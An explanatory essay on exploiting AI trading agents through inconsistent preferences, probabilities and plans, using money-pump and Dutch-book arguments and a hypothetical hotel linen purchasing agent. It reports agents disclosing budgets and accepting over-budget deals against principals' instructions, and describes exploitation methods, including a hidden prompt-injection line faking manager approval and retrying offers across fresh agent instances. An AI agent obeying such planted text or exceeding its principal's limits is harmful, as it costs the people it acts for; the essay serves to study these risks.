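# Exploitation of AI agents through inconsistent preferences, plans and objectives

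## What it means to exploit an inconsistent agent

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that uses tools and instructions to take a series of actions for someone. Some agents buy, sell and negotiate, which involves many separate choices that may conflict. For example, an agent may choose one product over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Exploitation by inconsistency is the profit a trading partner can sometimes make from such conflicts without giving the agent false information or planting commands.

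Agents already trade on people's behalf. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes retailers starting to use software to choose stock and bargain with suppliers. The software company Pactum claims on its website that Walmart has used its bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 of its employees for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, which the agents closed without employees' prior approval.

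In a hypothetical example, a small hotel needs a year's supply of linen. The manager gives a purchasing agent a budget, an email account and three criteria (price, delivery time and cloth quality), and the agent deals with wholesalers over a week or two. The hotel is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Each wholesaler is a counterparty, a party that deals with the agent and may gain from its mistakes. A counterparty may also be an agent.

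A model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory, a role and an order of steps. The hotel's scaffold opens a new session every morning and passes it the previous day's notes. Each session is an instance, one running copy of the model with its own context, so the instance that answers email on Thursday has no information about Monday except what is in the notes. Project Deal had the same parts. Each agent's instructions came from an interview with the employee it represented, and a program chose at random which agent would act next. Four separate markets ran at once, and every employee was represented in all of them.

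### Three kinds of inconsistency

To say that an agent prefers A to B means here only that it would choose A if it could have either. Preferences are transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A sensible-looking rule can break this requirement. Suppose the hotel's agent takes whichever contract is better on at least two of its three criteria, and the wholesaler's contracts rank as follows:

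| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Delivery time | B | C | A |
| Cloth | C | A | B |

An agent compares three options on price, cloth and delivery, and prefers whichever of two options is better on more of these criteria. A beats B on price and cloth, B beats C on price and delivery, and C beats A on delivery and cloth. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, although no single comparison looks foolish. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) cites an example of this form from 1954.

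An agent's preferences can also be inconsistent in how much it will pay, even if they are not circular. Many agents learn what their principal wants by asking a language model how much the person would pay for an item. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these answers agree with each other. For example, the gap between the stated prices of two items should equal the payment at which the person would be indifferent to swapping them. The results suggest that no single utility function (a number for each option, measuring how much the person wants it) can faithfully summarise the answers. Suppose the hotel's agent will pay at most $60 for a set of fine towels and $50 for a plain set, but will pay $20 to exchange plain for fine. The wholesaler can sell it the plain set for $50 and then the exchange for $20, so the hotel pays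 $70 for towels that its agent would not have bought outright for more than $60.

The second kind of inconsistency is between probability estimates. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the simplest case. Someone assigns a probability of 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial. They will therefore pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. The two bets cost $1.02 and return exactly $1, so the bettor loses 2 cents either way.

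*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books in the probabilities that language-model agents state, adds up the agent's gains and losses over all its bets. The total comes to

$$\text{total payoff} = \sum_{j\,:\,H_j \text{ happens}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\text{all } j} q_j s_j$$

Here H_j is the event bet j is on, q_j is the probability the agent gives that event, and s_j is the stake, which is negative when the agent sells the bet instead of buying it. The first sum is what the winning bets return, and the second is what the agent paid for all of its bets. A Dutch book exists if someone can choose stakes that make the total negative whichever events happen. In the 0.51 case, both stakes are $1 and exactly one event happens, so the total is always 1 − 1.02, a loss of two cents.

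The paper tests for three faults of this type, which can be illustrated with linen deliveries. First, an agent's probabilities for "on time" and "late" may not add up to one, as in the case above. Second, the agent may give different probabilities to the same event when it is worded differently, such as 0.55 for "the linen arrives by Friday" and 0.48 for "the linen does not miss the Friday deadline". A counterparty can then sell the agent a bet that pays $100 on the first wording for $55, buy the same bet on the second wording from it for $48, and keep $7 whether or not the linen arrives on time. Third, the agent may think arrival by Thursday is more likely than arrival by Friday, although any linen that arrives by Thursday has also arrived by Friday.

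The third kind, dynamic inconsistency, is making a plan and then preferring to depart from it without any new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the usual human version. People value a reward more as it gets closer, so a small reward close at hand can overtake a larger, later one, and someone who sincerely plans to save for retirement spends the money each time the moment to save arrives. The hotel's agent could do something similar if its instances weigh cost and speed differently. Suppose it has placed an order with express delivery. On Monday, an instance that gives more weight to cost pays a $10 fee to change the order to economy. On Thursday, an instance that gives more weight to speed pays $10 to change it back. The hotel has spent $20 to end up with its original order. Each day's preferences may be transitive, and the conflict appears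 only across the two days. If the manager had written on Wednesday that a wedding party was arriving early, changing back to express would have been a reasonable response to new information rather than an inconsistency.

### A money pump, trade by trade

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. In the linen contracts example, the agent has circular preferences. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange the contract it holds for one it prefers. It has signed contract A and has $100 left for fees.

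| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Fee | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 | $99 |
| 2 | C | B | $1 | $98 |
| 3 | B | A | $1 | $97 |

After the third trade, the agent holds contract A again but has $3 less. The wholesaler has described every contract truthfully and delivered what it promised. The agent's preferences haven't changed, so the wholesaler can offer C again.

Gustafsson retells an example that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A candidate for an academic post has three job offers and prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, basing some of these preferences on pay and others on title. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate is back at the original offer and has paid the dean $60.

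The example assumes that the agent's preference for C over A is strong enough to survive the fee, so that the agent would rather have C and $99 than A and $100. It also assumes that the fee is something the principal wants to keep. As Gustafsson notes, a person who does not care about having more money does nothing irrational by giving it away. The fee could equally be hours of work or a loss of quality. The agent in the table also judges each offer as though it were the only choice it would ever face, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent that foresaw all three offers might refuse one of them. The next section covers foresight and other ways to avoid exploitation.

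### Telling inconsistency from other ways to lose

Agents lose money for many reasons, most of them unrelated to circular preferences. The test for whether inconsistency caused a loss is whether any agent with the same information but consistent preferences, probabilities and plans would have accepted and refused exactly the same offers. If so, the loss has another cause.

The condition about information matters because a better-informed party has an advantage over anyone. Gustafsson requires that the victim of a money pump know the whole set-up in advance, since being exploited by someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. The hotel's agent does not know in advance which offers will come, so by his standard its $3 loss would not prove that its preferences are irrational. The question here is weaker and concerns only what caused the loss.

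The linen circle passes this test easily. An agent with consistent preferences ranks the three contracts from worst to best and pays only to move up. It therefore makes at most two paid swaps and never pays to return to its first contract, so no ranking could produce the three trades in the table. A corresponding theorem holds for probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny each proved in 1955 that if betting odds obey the laws of probability, no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss, provided the bets are restricted in certain ways, for instance to a finite number.

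Now suppose a wholesaler sends a forged certificate of organic cotton, and the agent pays $400 extra for the linen. An agent with perfectly ordered preferences would have paid the $400 too, given the same certificate. The hotel is the victim of deception, and the remedy is to check certificates.

Prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction, is harder to classify. For example, a quotation contains a white-on-white line stating that the manager has approved twice the quantity, and the agent orders that amount. The agent's error is about who wrote the line. Even if the order goes against the agent's goal, it doesn't show that the agent is inconsistent, because a consistent agent that wants above all to follow the manager's instructions would place the same order if it believed the line was one of them.

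A poor bargain is the easiest case to confuse with exploitation through inconsistency, because neither involves a trick. In Project Deal, the same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the selling, and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. But an agent that is always willing to accept any price above $30 is consistent when it takes $38. Other agents bargain badly by revealing too much. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an experiment with models that are now old, told buyer agents not to disclose their budgets unless strictly necessary, but many disclosed them readily. A seller who knows a buyer's budget can ask for just under it, even if the buyer's preferences are consistent.

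In the same experiment, two weak models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-7B, accepted deals above their budget in over 10% of cases. Each of those deals broke an instruction from the principal, but it is evidence of inconsistency only if the agent also rejects such deals in the same circumstances.

A loss can have more than one of these causes. If a wholesaler sells the hotel the falsely certified linen and then runs the three swaps, the forgery accounts for $400 of the loss and the swaps for $3.

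### Repetition, speed and retries

Three dollars is a trivial sum, and an inconsistency by itself costs nothing. The encyclopedia's entry on Dutch book arguments makes this point about inconsistent probabilities. Someone clever enough to exploit the agent may never turn up, the agent can decline to bet, and a careless opponent could even take the wrong side and give the agent a sure gain. Inconsistency is more likely to lead to a loss when the other side is trying to maximise its profit and the agent has to trade. A purchasing agent is closer to that position than most shoppers are, because its job is to answer offers from people who want its principal's money.

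Small losses become large when they are repeated. The linen circle costs the agent $3 a round, so 33 rounds reduce $100 to $1. An agent that answers within a minute completes those 99 trades within 99 minutes, before a manager who reads the accounts once a week sees any of them. Raising the stakes also increases the loss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* treats a Dutch book as either present or absent, because any loss above zero can be multiplied by multiplying all the stakes. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.51 to an event and 0.51 to its complement loses two cents on stakes of $1 and $200 on stakes of $10,000.

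A counterparty can also exploit an agent's tendency to accept the first offer it receives. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. All the models they tested favoured the first proposal so strongly that responding quickly carried a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Whether this counts as inconsistency depends on which offers the agent has when it chooses. An agent that stops at the first acceptable offer to save time may be acting on a settled preference. If it has two offers in hand and takes whichever arrived first, its choice reverses with the order of arrival, and a seller who can control the order can exploit that.

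A counterparty who can retry can exploit an agent without knowing in advance where its preferences conflict. It can ask the agent to compare pairs of products, reword the questions, and start a new session whenever an attempt fails. Twenty products contain 1,140 sets of three. If the agent's preferences run in a circle in one set out of a hundred, a seller has about eleven circles to find. A human buyer would probably grow suspicious by the fourth strange offer from the same seller, but a new instance of the agent has no reason to if its notes leave out the first three.

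The principal may not notice either. In Project Deal, employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning an even deal. The weaker model's deals averaged 4.06 and the stronger model's 4.05, although the weaker model sold for less and paid more. Poor bargaining caused those losses, but a few dollars lost through a cycle of trades would be no easier to notice.

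## What money-pump and Dutch-book arguments establish

The hotel's agent lost $3 on the linen contracts partly because it judged each offer as though no other would follow. A defender of circular preferences can therefore blame the loss on shortsightedness. Gustafsson tries to rule out that excuse by showing that an otherwise rational agent with faulty preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing all the offers in advance. If he succeeds, the fault lies in the preferences.

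His larger aim is to defend expected utility theory, on which a rational agent ranks uncertain options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. In symbols, the agent likes option X at least as much as option Y if and only if

$$\sum_{o} u(o)\,p_X(o) \;\ge\; \sum_{o} u(o)\,p_Y(o)$$

Here u(o) measures how much the agent wants outcome o, and p_X(o) is the probability of that outcome under option X. For options with finitely many possible outcomes, the theory follows from four requirements. Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity is the requirement from the linen circle, extended here to cover indifference as well as preference. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change how the agent ranks them. Continuity means that if the agent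 prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B to the gamble when that chance is low enough. Gustafsson offers money pumps for the first three requirements but says he has only something close to one for continuity.

### What foresight changes

Suppose the wholesaler repeats the earlier scheme with an agent that holds A and $100. The wholesaler offers C, then B, then A for $1 each, and stops making offers as soon as the agent refuses one. An agent that knows this schedule can reason backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction.

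At the third offer, the agent would hold B and $98 and would pay $1 for A, leaving it with A and $97. At the second offer, it would hold C and $99. Accepting B would lead to A and $97, so it would refuse and keep C and $99, which it prefers. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C and $99, which the agent prefers to A and $100. It accepts the first trade and refuses the second, so it pays only $1, for a contract it prefers to its old one, and the wholesaler cannot use the trades as a money pump.

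One change to the scheme is enough to catch this agent too. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes a persistent exploiter, who repeats any offer that the agent refuses. There are still three offers in total. At the last of them the agent always accepts, because whichever contract it holds, the wholesaler is offering the one it prefers. The earlier choices then look like this:

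| Choice | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second offer, holding C | A and $97 | B and $98 | Accepts |
| Second offer, holding A | B and $98 | C and $99 | Accepts |
| First offer, holding A | A and $97 | B and $98 | Accepts |

The agent foresees the whole scheme and still makes all three trades. Refusing the first offer would only delay the sequence, and the agent would end up with B, which it likes less than A minus $3.

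This pump relies on the agent assuming, when it works out where a refusal would lead, that it would choose sensibly afterwards. But by the agent's own reasoning the refusal would be a mistake, and an agent that has just made one mistake has less reason to trust its next choice. If it expected to choose badly after refusing, refusing might be its best move.

Gustafsson therefore prefers a pump in which the payment comes first. The wholesaler makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the talks:

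1. Pay $1 and keep contract A.
2. Exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. Exchange A for C, free of charge.

An agent that refused all three offers would keep A without paying. But this agent would take C at the third offer, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and it would take B. The first offer is then effectively a choice between A with $99 and B with $100. The agent prefers A by more than a dollar, so it pays. The hotel has spent a dollar to prevent its own agent from making those later choices.

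Since the agent's best choice at every point ends the talks, it never has to predict what it would do after a mistake. It only has to expect that it will choose rationally if its earlier choices were rational. Gustafsson extends the sequence to preference cycles of any length. If the preferences also stay the same when the agent's money changes by the same small amount in every option, he can extend the sequence until the agent pays more than $1,000,000 to keep what it already had.

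A critic might object that money-pump arguments would also condemn consistent agents, because an endless series of offers can exploit them too. Suppose a trader keeps raising a cash gift, but anyone who never stops accepting must return everything and pay a fee. Each acceptance looks like an improvement, but accepting every offer leads to a loss. Gustafsson again appeals to foresight, arguing that an agent that expected to accept every later offer would see that accepting the first one leads to the fee, and would refuse it. So a consistent agent with foresight never has to accept every offer, but foresight does not protect the agent with the linen circle.

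### Sticking to a plan

In the pump with the upfront payment, the agent could have kept contract A without paying anything by refusing three times. It might decide on Monday morning to do this and then stick to the plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan one has adopted even at points where one would have chosen differently without it.

Gustafsson replies by asking why the agent would turn down the third offer, when it holds A, prefers C and can have C for free. He finds six answers in the literature and concludes that none of them works as a defence of circular preferences.

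The agent might act against its preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the agent's preferences are supposed to reflect everything it cares about already. A supporter of resolute choice can point out that following the plan turns out better than never having made one. Gustafsson allows that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan on Monday, when the alternative is losing a dollar. By the third offer, however, the alternative is contract C, which the agent prefers to what the plan would give it.

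Alternatively, adopting the plan might change the agent's preferences so that it likes A best. The wholesaler then earns nothing, but the agent has escaped by giving up its circular preferences, which is what Gustafsson said it should do. Or the plan might remove the agent's ability to accept. Gustafsson objects that binding oneself in this way is an extra option, which the original problem did not include. If it were included, it could carry a price high enough to make it unattractive.

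Two more answers suppose that the agent wants to keep its plans, or to avoid being pumped, as an end in itself. In one, this is a preference about its preferences, and in the other it is part of how the agent values outcomes. Gustafsson regards both as forms of the sunk-cost mistake. Having made a plan on Monday does not make contract A any better at the third offer. The sixth, more modest answer is that the agent should follow its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This cannot help with the linen circle, because the agent prefers C, but it matters when the agent cannot rank its options.

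These replies concern whether circular preferences are rational, but the hotel's manager is worried about losing money. If the scaffold blocks every change of contract after the first, the hotel keeps its money, whatever one thinks of the agent's preferences. Gustafsson makes this distinction himself, writing that he is defending money-pump arguments and not money pumps as effective exploitation schemes. The philosopher Ahmed, whose work he discusses, recommends avoiding, where possible, any choice that may lead to a result one would not have picked from the full list of plans. An agent with circular preferences that follows this rule refuses to pay upfront. Gustafsson argues that such an agent is still irrational, and he dismisses Ahmed's answer that it at least avoids exploitation as irrelevant. That answer is the relevant one for anyone who owns the money, although Gustafsson also builds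 another pump, using gambles, that exploits agents that follow the rule.

### Preferences that change as a reward comes closer

In all of these pumps, the agent's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. An agent whose preferences change on a predictable schedule can lose money in a different way.

Suppose a supplier owes the hotel a $100 rebate, due on day 10, and the agent halves the value of anything that is not immediate. The supplier offers to pay $120 on day 11 instead.

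| | $100 on day 10 | $120 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent on day 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Value to the agent on day 10 | 100 | 60 |

On day 0 the agent pays $1 to switch to the larger rebate, because it values that rebate at $60 and the smaller one at $50. On day 10 it pays another $1 to switch back, because it can now get the smaller rebate of $100 at once and still values the larger one at only $60. The hotel ends up with its original rebate and $2 less, even though nothing happened in between that the agent did not expect.

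The preference reversal comes from a discount that applies equally to tomorrow and next month but not to today. Valuing the future less does not by itself cause a reversal. On day 10, an agent that took 10% off for every day of delay would value $120 on day 11 at $108, against $100 for the immediate payment. On day 0 it would scale both values down by the same factor, so it would prefer the $120 on both days.

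If the agent foresees its change of mind, it knows on day 0 that if it pays $1 for the $120 rebate, it will pay another $1 on day 10 to switch back and will collect only $100. On day 0 it values this outcome at 48.5, against 50 for doing nothing, so it refuses the first exchange and loses no money. But it also never gets the larger rebate, which it wanted on day 0. It would pay up to $10 for an irreversible exchange that secured that rebate.

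A supplier can exploit this foresight. Suppose the hotel holds the $120 rebate from the start, and the supplier announces that on day 10 it will offer to swap the rebate for $100 in cash, for a $1 fee. The agent predicts that it will accept. On day 0 it values that outcome at only 49.5, compared with 60 for keeping the rebate. The supplier then offers to cancel the day-10 offer for $5, and the agent agrees because 60 less 5 is 55, which is still more than 49.5. The hotel has paid $5 to keep a rebate that it could have kept for free by declining the swap on day 10.

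This agent is less clearly irrational than the one in the linen case. Gustafsson argues that the successive stages of an agent with unchanging preferences should have no difficulty coordinating, because they all want the same thing and each one knows what the earlier ones chose. The discounting agent wants different things on day 0 and day 10, so it resembles two people who can each choose sensibly and still end up with a result that is worse for both.

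### Options the agent cannot rank

Some agents have gaps in their preferences but no circles. Suppose the hotel's agent can buy cotton linen for $5,000 (A+), the same linen for $5,050 (A), or bamboo linen that is softer but may wear out sooner (B). It prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either. If it were indifferent between A+ and B, adding $50 to the price of cotton would make it prefer bamboo. Instead, it still cannot rank the two after the price rises. Gustafsson uses this insensitivity to small costs to distinguish a gap from indifference.

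The wholesaler can exploit this gap. The agent exchanges A+ for B, and then B for A. Neither exchange goes against any of the agent's preferences, yet the hotel now pays $50 more for the same cotton.

The scheme is an unreliable way to make money. The agent's preferences don't require it to accept either exchange, and if it stops at bamboo, the wholesaler has only swapped one contract for another. Gustafsson also thinks that a rational agent with foresight would refuse the first exchange, because no result of accepting it is better than A+ and one possible result is worse.

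He then turns that caution against the agent. It holds the cotton contract at $5,000, and the wholesaler makes up to four offers, each of which ends the talks if the agent accepts:

| Offer | Result of accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the cotton, pays $50 |
| 2 | Keeps the cotton, pays $100 |
| 3 | Takes the bamboo, pays nothing |
| 4 | Takes the bamboo, pays $50 |

The agent could keep its cotton for free by refusing every offer. At the fourth offer, it could go either way, because it cannot rank free cotton against bamboo with a $50 fee. Taking the free bamboo at the third offer is therefore the cautious choice, because continuing might mean paying $50 for the same bamboo and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers. At the second offer, the agent is therefore choosing between cotton with a $100 fee and free bamboo. It cannot rank these either, so it might pay the $100. To avoid that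 risk, the cautious agent pays $50 at the first offer for cotton it already had.

A simple way for the agent to avoid both schemes is to remember what it has turned down and never choose anything worse. After it exchanges A+ for bamboo, it will not take A. In the scheme with four offers, an agent that has refused to pay $50 for the cotton will not pay $100 for it later, and an agent that has refused free bamboo will not pay for bamboo. It can therefore refuse the first offer safely, and it ends with either free cotton or free bamboo.

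If the agent's definite preferences are transitive and it may always keep what it holds, the rule never makes it refuse something it prefers to what it holds. Suppose the agent holds Z, and the rule forbids it to take X because it once turned down T, which it prefers to X. If it preferred X to Z, then by transitivity it would also prefer T to Z. But an agent that follows its preferences and the rule never ends up holding something worse than an option it has turned down. So it does not prefer X to Z.

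Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, the sixth form of resolute choice, under which the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that his four-offer money pump would fail if rationality required agents to follow this rule, but he denies that it does. The free bamboo is gone by the fourth offer, and he sees no reason why having refused it should count against paying $50 for bamboo. This seems a fair point about what rationality requires, but it does little to show that agents with gaps in their preferences will lose money, because agents that follow the rule are safe even if rationality doesn't require them to follow it.

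A better objection concerns the condition about transitive preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but cannot rank A against C. Given a choice between A and C, it may take C. It will then pay a cent to trade C for B and another cent to trade B for A, ending up two cents poorer than if it had taken A at the start. Here the look-back rule does make the agent act against a preference, because it has to refuse B, which it prefers to C.

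An agent that expects the later offers knows that taking C leads to A minus two cents, so it takes A. It would even pay a cent for A at the beginning to avoid the later offers. The agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had, although paying to have fewer options looks odd. The pump still works on an agent that doesn't know the offers in advance, and a purchasing agent seldom knows what a supplier will offer next.

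The rule also depends on memory. If Monday's instance gives up A+ and leaves no record, Tuesday's instance won't know to compare A with A+.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so anyone who rejects his money pump for preference gaps can resist them as well. His argument against preference circles does not assume completeness, so this dispute does not affect it.

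### Deciding one offer at a time

Rabinowicz finds that the exploitation set-ups he examines, whether they use preferences or probabilities, require a "disunified" agent. Such an agent decides on each offer separately instead of choosing among whole combinations of acceptances and refusals. Foresight does not make an agent unified, because an agent that reasons backwards from the last offer still makes only one decision at each step.

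A Dutch book made from three bets illustrates the condition. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to the linen arriving on Monday, 0.3 to Tuesday, and 0.5 to one of those two days. A counterparty sells it $100 bets on Monday and on Tuesday for $30 each, and buys from it a $100 bet on "Monday or Tuesday" for $50. The agent has paid $60 and received $50. If the linen comes on either day, the agent wins $100 on one bet and owes $100 on another. If the linen comes later, no bet pays out, so the agent loses $10 in every case.

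If the agent considered the three bets together and added up the payoffs, it would see the $10 loss and decline the package. Rabinowicz does not think that accepting the bets one by one but rejecting the package must involve a logical error, because the value of a whole can differ from the sum of its parts. A knife and fork, for example, are more useful together than two knives. He allows one exception to his claim about disunity. An agent that assigns the wrong probability to a logical truth can lose on a single bet, but only if it fails to recognise the logical truth or does not mind losing.

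Looking at everything together is easy when the bets lie side by side and much harder when they come on different days. Rabinowicz uses an example by the philosopher David Christensen, which fits the hotel with little change. On Monday, the agent suspects that on Tuesday it may be too gloomy about a delivery. It gives a probability of 0.2 to the event that Tuesday's estimate of arrival on time will be one half or lower. If that happens, it thinks, the true chance will still be 0.75. On Monday the counterparty sells it two bets:

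- For $1, a bet that pays $5 if Tuesday's estimate is one half or lower.
- For $15, a bet that pays $20 if the linen arrives on time, with a full refund if Tuesday's estimate is above one half.

Both prices are fair by Monday's probabilities. If Tuesday's estimate is low, the counterparty offers to buy a $20 bet on punctual arrival from the agent for $10, a price that is acceptable by Tuesday's probabilities.

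| | Tuesday's estimate is above one half | Tuesday's estimate is one half or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the estimate | −$1 | +$4 |
| Bets on the delivery | $0 (refund) | −$15 + $10 = −$5 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

The agent has violated the reflection principle, which requires its current probabilities to match the ones it expects to hold later. Rabinowicz doubts that the principle holds in general, since people can have good grounds for expecting their judgment to get worse. On Monday, the agent may well be right to distrust the probabilities it will hold on Tuesday. A counterparty can still profit from the difference between the two days' probabilities, so a guaranteed loss does not by itself show that any single judgment was unreasonable.

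An agent that knows about Tuesday's offer might try to avoid the loss by refusing Monday's bets. The philosopher Brian Skyrms answered this with a persistent bookmaker, whose Tuesday offer doesn't depend on whether the agent took Monday's bets, and who adds a small reward for every bet the agent takes. If the reward is 10 cents, the agent calculates on Monday that taking each bet leaves it 10 cents better off than refusing, whatever it does on Tuesday. So it takes the bets, and loses 80 cents if the later offer never comes and 70 cents if it does.

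Isaac Levi, another philosopher, objected that such an agent does nothing irrational. On Monday it can predict Tuesday's choice but cannot make it, so it cannot choose to refuse everything. Levi said that the agent pays a tax on its preferences, and that reason does not require avoiding a tax. Rabinowicz responded by changing the set-up so that the agent could fix the whole sequence on Monday but doesn't think of doing so. It is then in the same position as an agent that takes three simultaneous bets one by one. Levi replied that ignoring an available option is itself irrational, so the fault lies in deciding piecemeal and not in the agent's probabilities. Rabinowicz found this too demanding, because hardly anyone considers every version of every option.

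He concludes only that consistency protects agents that will make their decisions separately, and that an agent that could always choose whole plans would need it less. He adds that arguments about offers spread over time carry more weight than the classic Dutch book, because deciding separately over time is "a fact of life", while ignoring a bet on the same table takes deliberate effort. Most of a purchasing agent's decisions are spread over time.

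The persistent opponent in these examples also has to know the agent's probabilities, since nobody can design a Dutch book without them. Like Gustafsson, Rabinowicz rules out opponents who know more than the agent, so the agent has to know its own probabilities too, and he admits that this is a real assumption. A counterparty who only wants the money can know more than the agent does. If the counterparty is wrong about the agent, it can lose money, because it may be left with a contract it didn't want back.

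### What follows for AI systems

Some writers on AI have concluded from these arguments that one can predict how advanced systems will behave, because competition will force AI systems to avoid exploitation and only agents that maximise expected utility can avoid it. Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* rejects every step of this reasoning. Harris, who summarises the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, traces the reasoning to work by Stephen Omohundro in 2008.

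Competition may not remove exploitable preferences. Companies compete hard and still have them, in part because their boards often decide by majority vote. Animals tend to choose more consistently than humans do, even though humans are more sophisticated, which suggests that handling complex information may make choices less consistent. Bales also points out that computing choices that are safe against every possible pump is intractable, and that guarding against pumps no one will ever try wastes effort. Even complete protection would leave a system open to exploitation by better-informed traders.

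An agent can also avoid exploitation without being an expected-utility maximiser. The theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that many people cite here shows only that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility theory if and only if they meet the four requirements. The theorem doesn't cover losing money, so a money-pump argument is needed to show that violating a requirement leads to a loss, with all its assumptions about foresight, persistence and separate decisions.

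Bales focuses on continuity. An agent that violates it may pay a fixed price for any chance of something better, however small, which Harris reports that Bales calls "quasi-exploitability". The agent might win, so its loss isn't guaranteed. Gustafsson treats much the same behaviour as a mark of irrationality, but concedes that the principle he needs may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could keep for free. Bales sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to avoid this behaviour, and it may even be appropriate when the possible prize is very large. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also use the look-back rule to avoid the pumps built for gaps, and still not maximise expected utility.

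Bales argues that even a guarantee that a system maximises expected utility would do little to help predict its behaviour. Almost any agent can be described as maximising something, for instance by assigning positive utility to the outcome it is about to bring about and zero to every other. Prediction requires knowing the system's preferences, and that knowledge has to come from studying how developers train it. Once those preferences are known, utility theory may add nothing to the prediction.

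The arguments also don't establish how often exploitation happens. Gustafsson does not assume that money pumps are likely to arise. He argues that if a preference would force an agent into irrational behaviour in any possible situation, it is irrational in every situation, because being rational should not be a matter of luck. A manager could not use this principle to estimate how much money an agent will lose in a year. Gustafsson cites a 2016 finding by Arkes and colleagues that people do not let others pump them continuously, and suggests that people who change their preferences to escape have learned the lesson of the argument. He also considers whether competition would make pumping harmless. If many counterparties tried to exploit the same agent, each would earn less, but the agent would still lose its money.

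Harris ends by suggesting that AI systems might approximately avoid exploitation in particular settings, such as those where they are likely to meet it, including their dealings with humans and other agents. For example, if the hotel's agent were trained against many exploitative wholesalers, it might stop paying for swaps that lead back to the linen contract it started with, but still pay for such swaps on a product that its training left out.

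## Whether language models must be exploitable in principle

Inconsistency may come from how language models produce text as well as from gaps in training. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that this way of producing text guarantees conflicts among a model's probabilities and choices, however large the model becomes.

A language model takes a text and gives each word that might follow it a probability. Software then picks the likeliest word (greedy selection) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Goldstein's argument runs as follows:

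1. A model answers a question by scoring how likely each answer is to come next in the text. This is a different task from working out how likely an event is or how much an action is worth.
2. An ideally rational model's word probabilities would respect meaning. "Yes" would be as likely after "Will the linen arrive on Monday?" as "no" would be after "Will the linen fail to arrive on Monday?" Goldstein calls this semantic coherence.
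3. The model spreads its probability over several competing answers, because the texts it learned from disagree.
4. The model answers each question separately, so its answers to related questions can come from incompatible views.

Applied to linen deliveries, his example gives the model three views of the week:

| View | Weight | Monday | Tuesday | Monday or Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
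| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view obeys the laws of probability. Under greedy selection, the model outputs 30% for Monday and 40% for Tuesday, because view 1 has the largest weight. It outputs 30% for "Monday or Tuesday", because views 2 and 3 both give that figure and have a combined weight of 0.6. A counterparty can therefore sell it a $100 bet on Monday for $30 and one on Tuesday for $40, then buy a $100 bet on "Monday or Tuesday" from it for $30. As in the earlier three-bet Dutch book, any payouts cancel out, so the agent loses $40 whatever happens.

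Goldstein says that a person with the same doubts would take a weighted average of the three views and answer 21%, 25% and 46%. The first two figures sum to the third.

The argument about choices has the same form. Suppose the ranking A, B, C has a weight of 0.4, and the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A have weights of 0.2 each. Rankings with a total weight of 0.6 put A above B, and the total is the same for B above C and for C above A. If the model always chooses the option favored by more of the weight, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The linen contracts produced a cycle in much the same way, through a majority of criteria.

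Sampling makes a model easier to exploit because it can give different answers to the same question. If it picks A over B six times in ten, a wholesaler can repeat each offer to new instances until one accepts. Moving the agent from A to B and back takes about four offers on average (1/0.4 + 1/0.6) and earns the wholesaler two fees, provided the fees are too small to change the odds.

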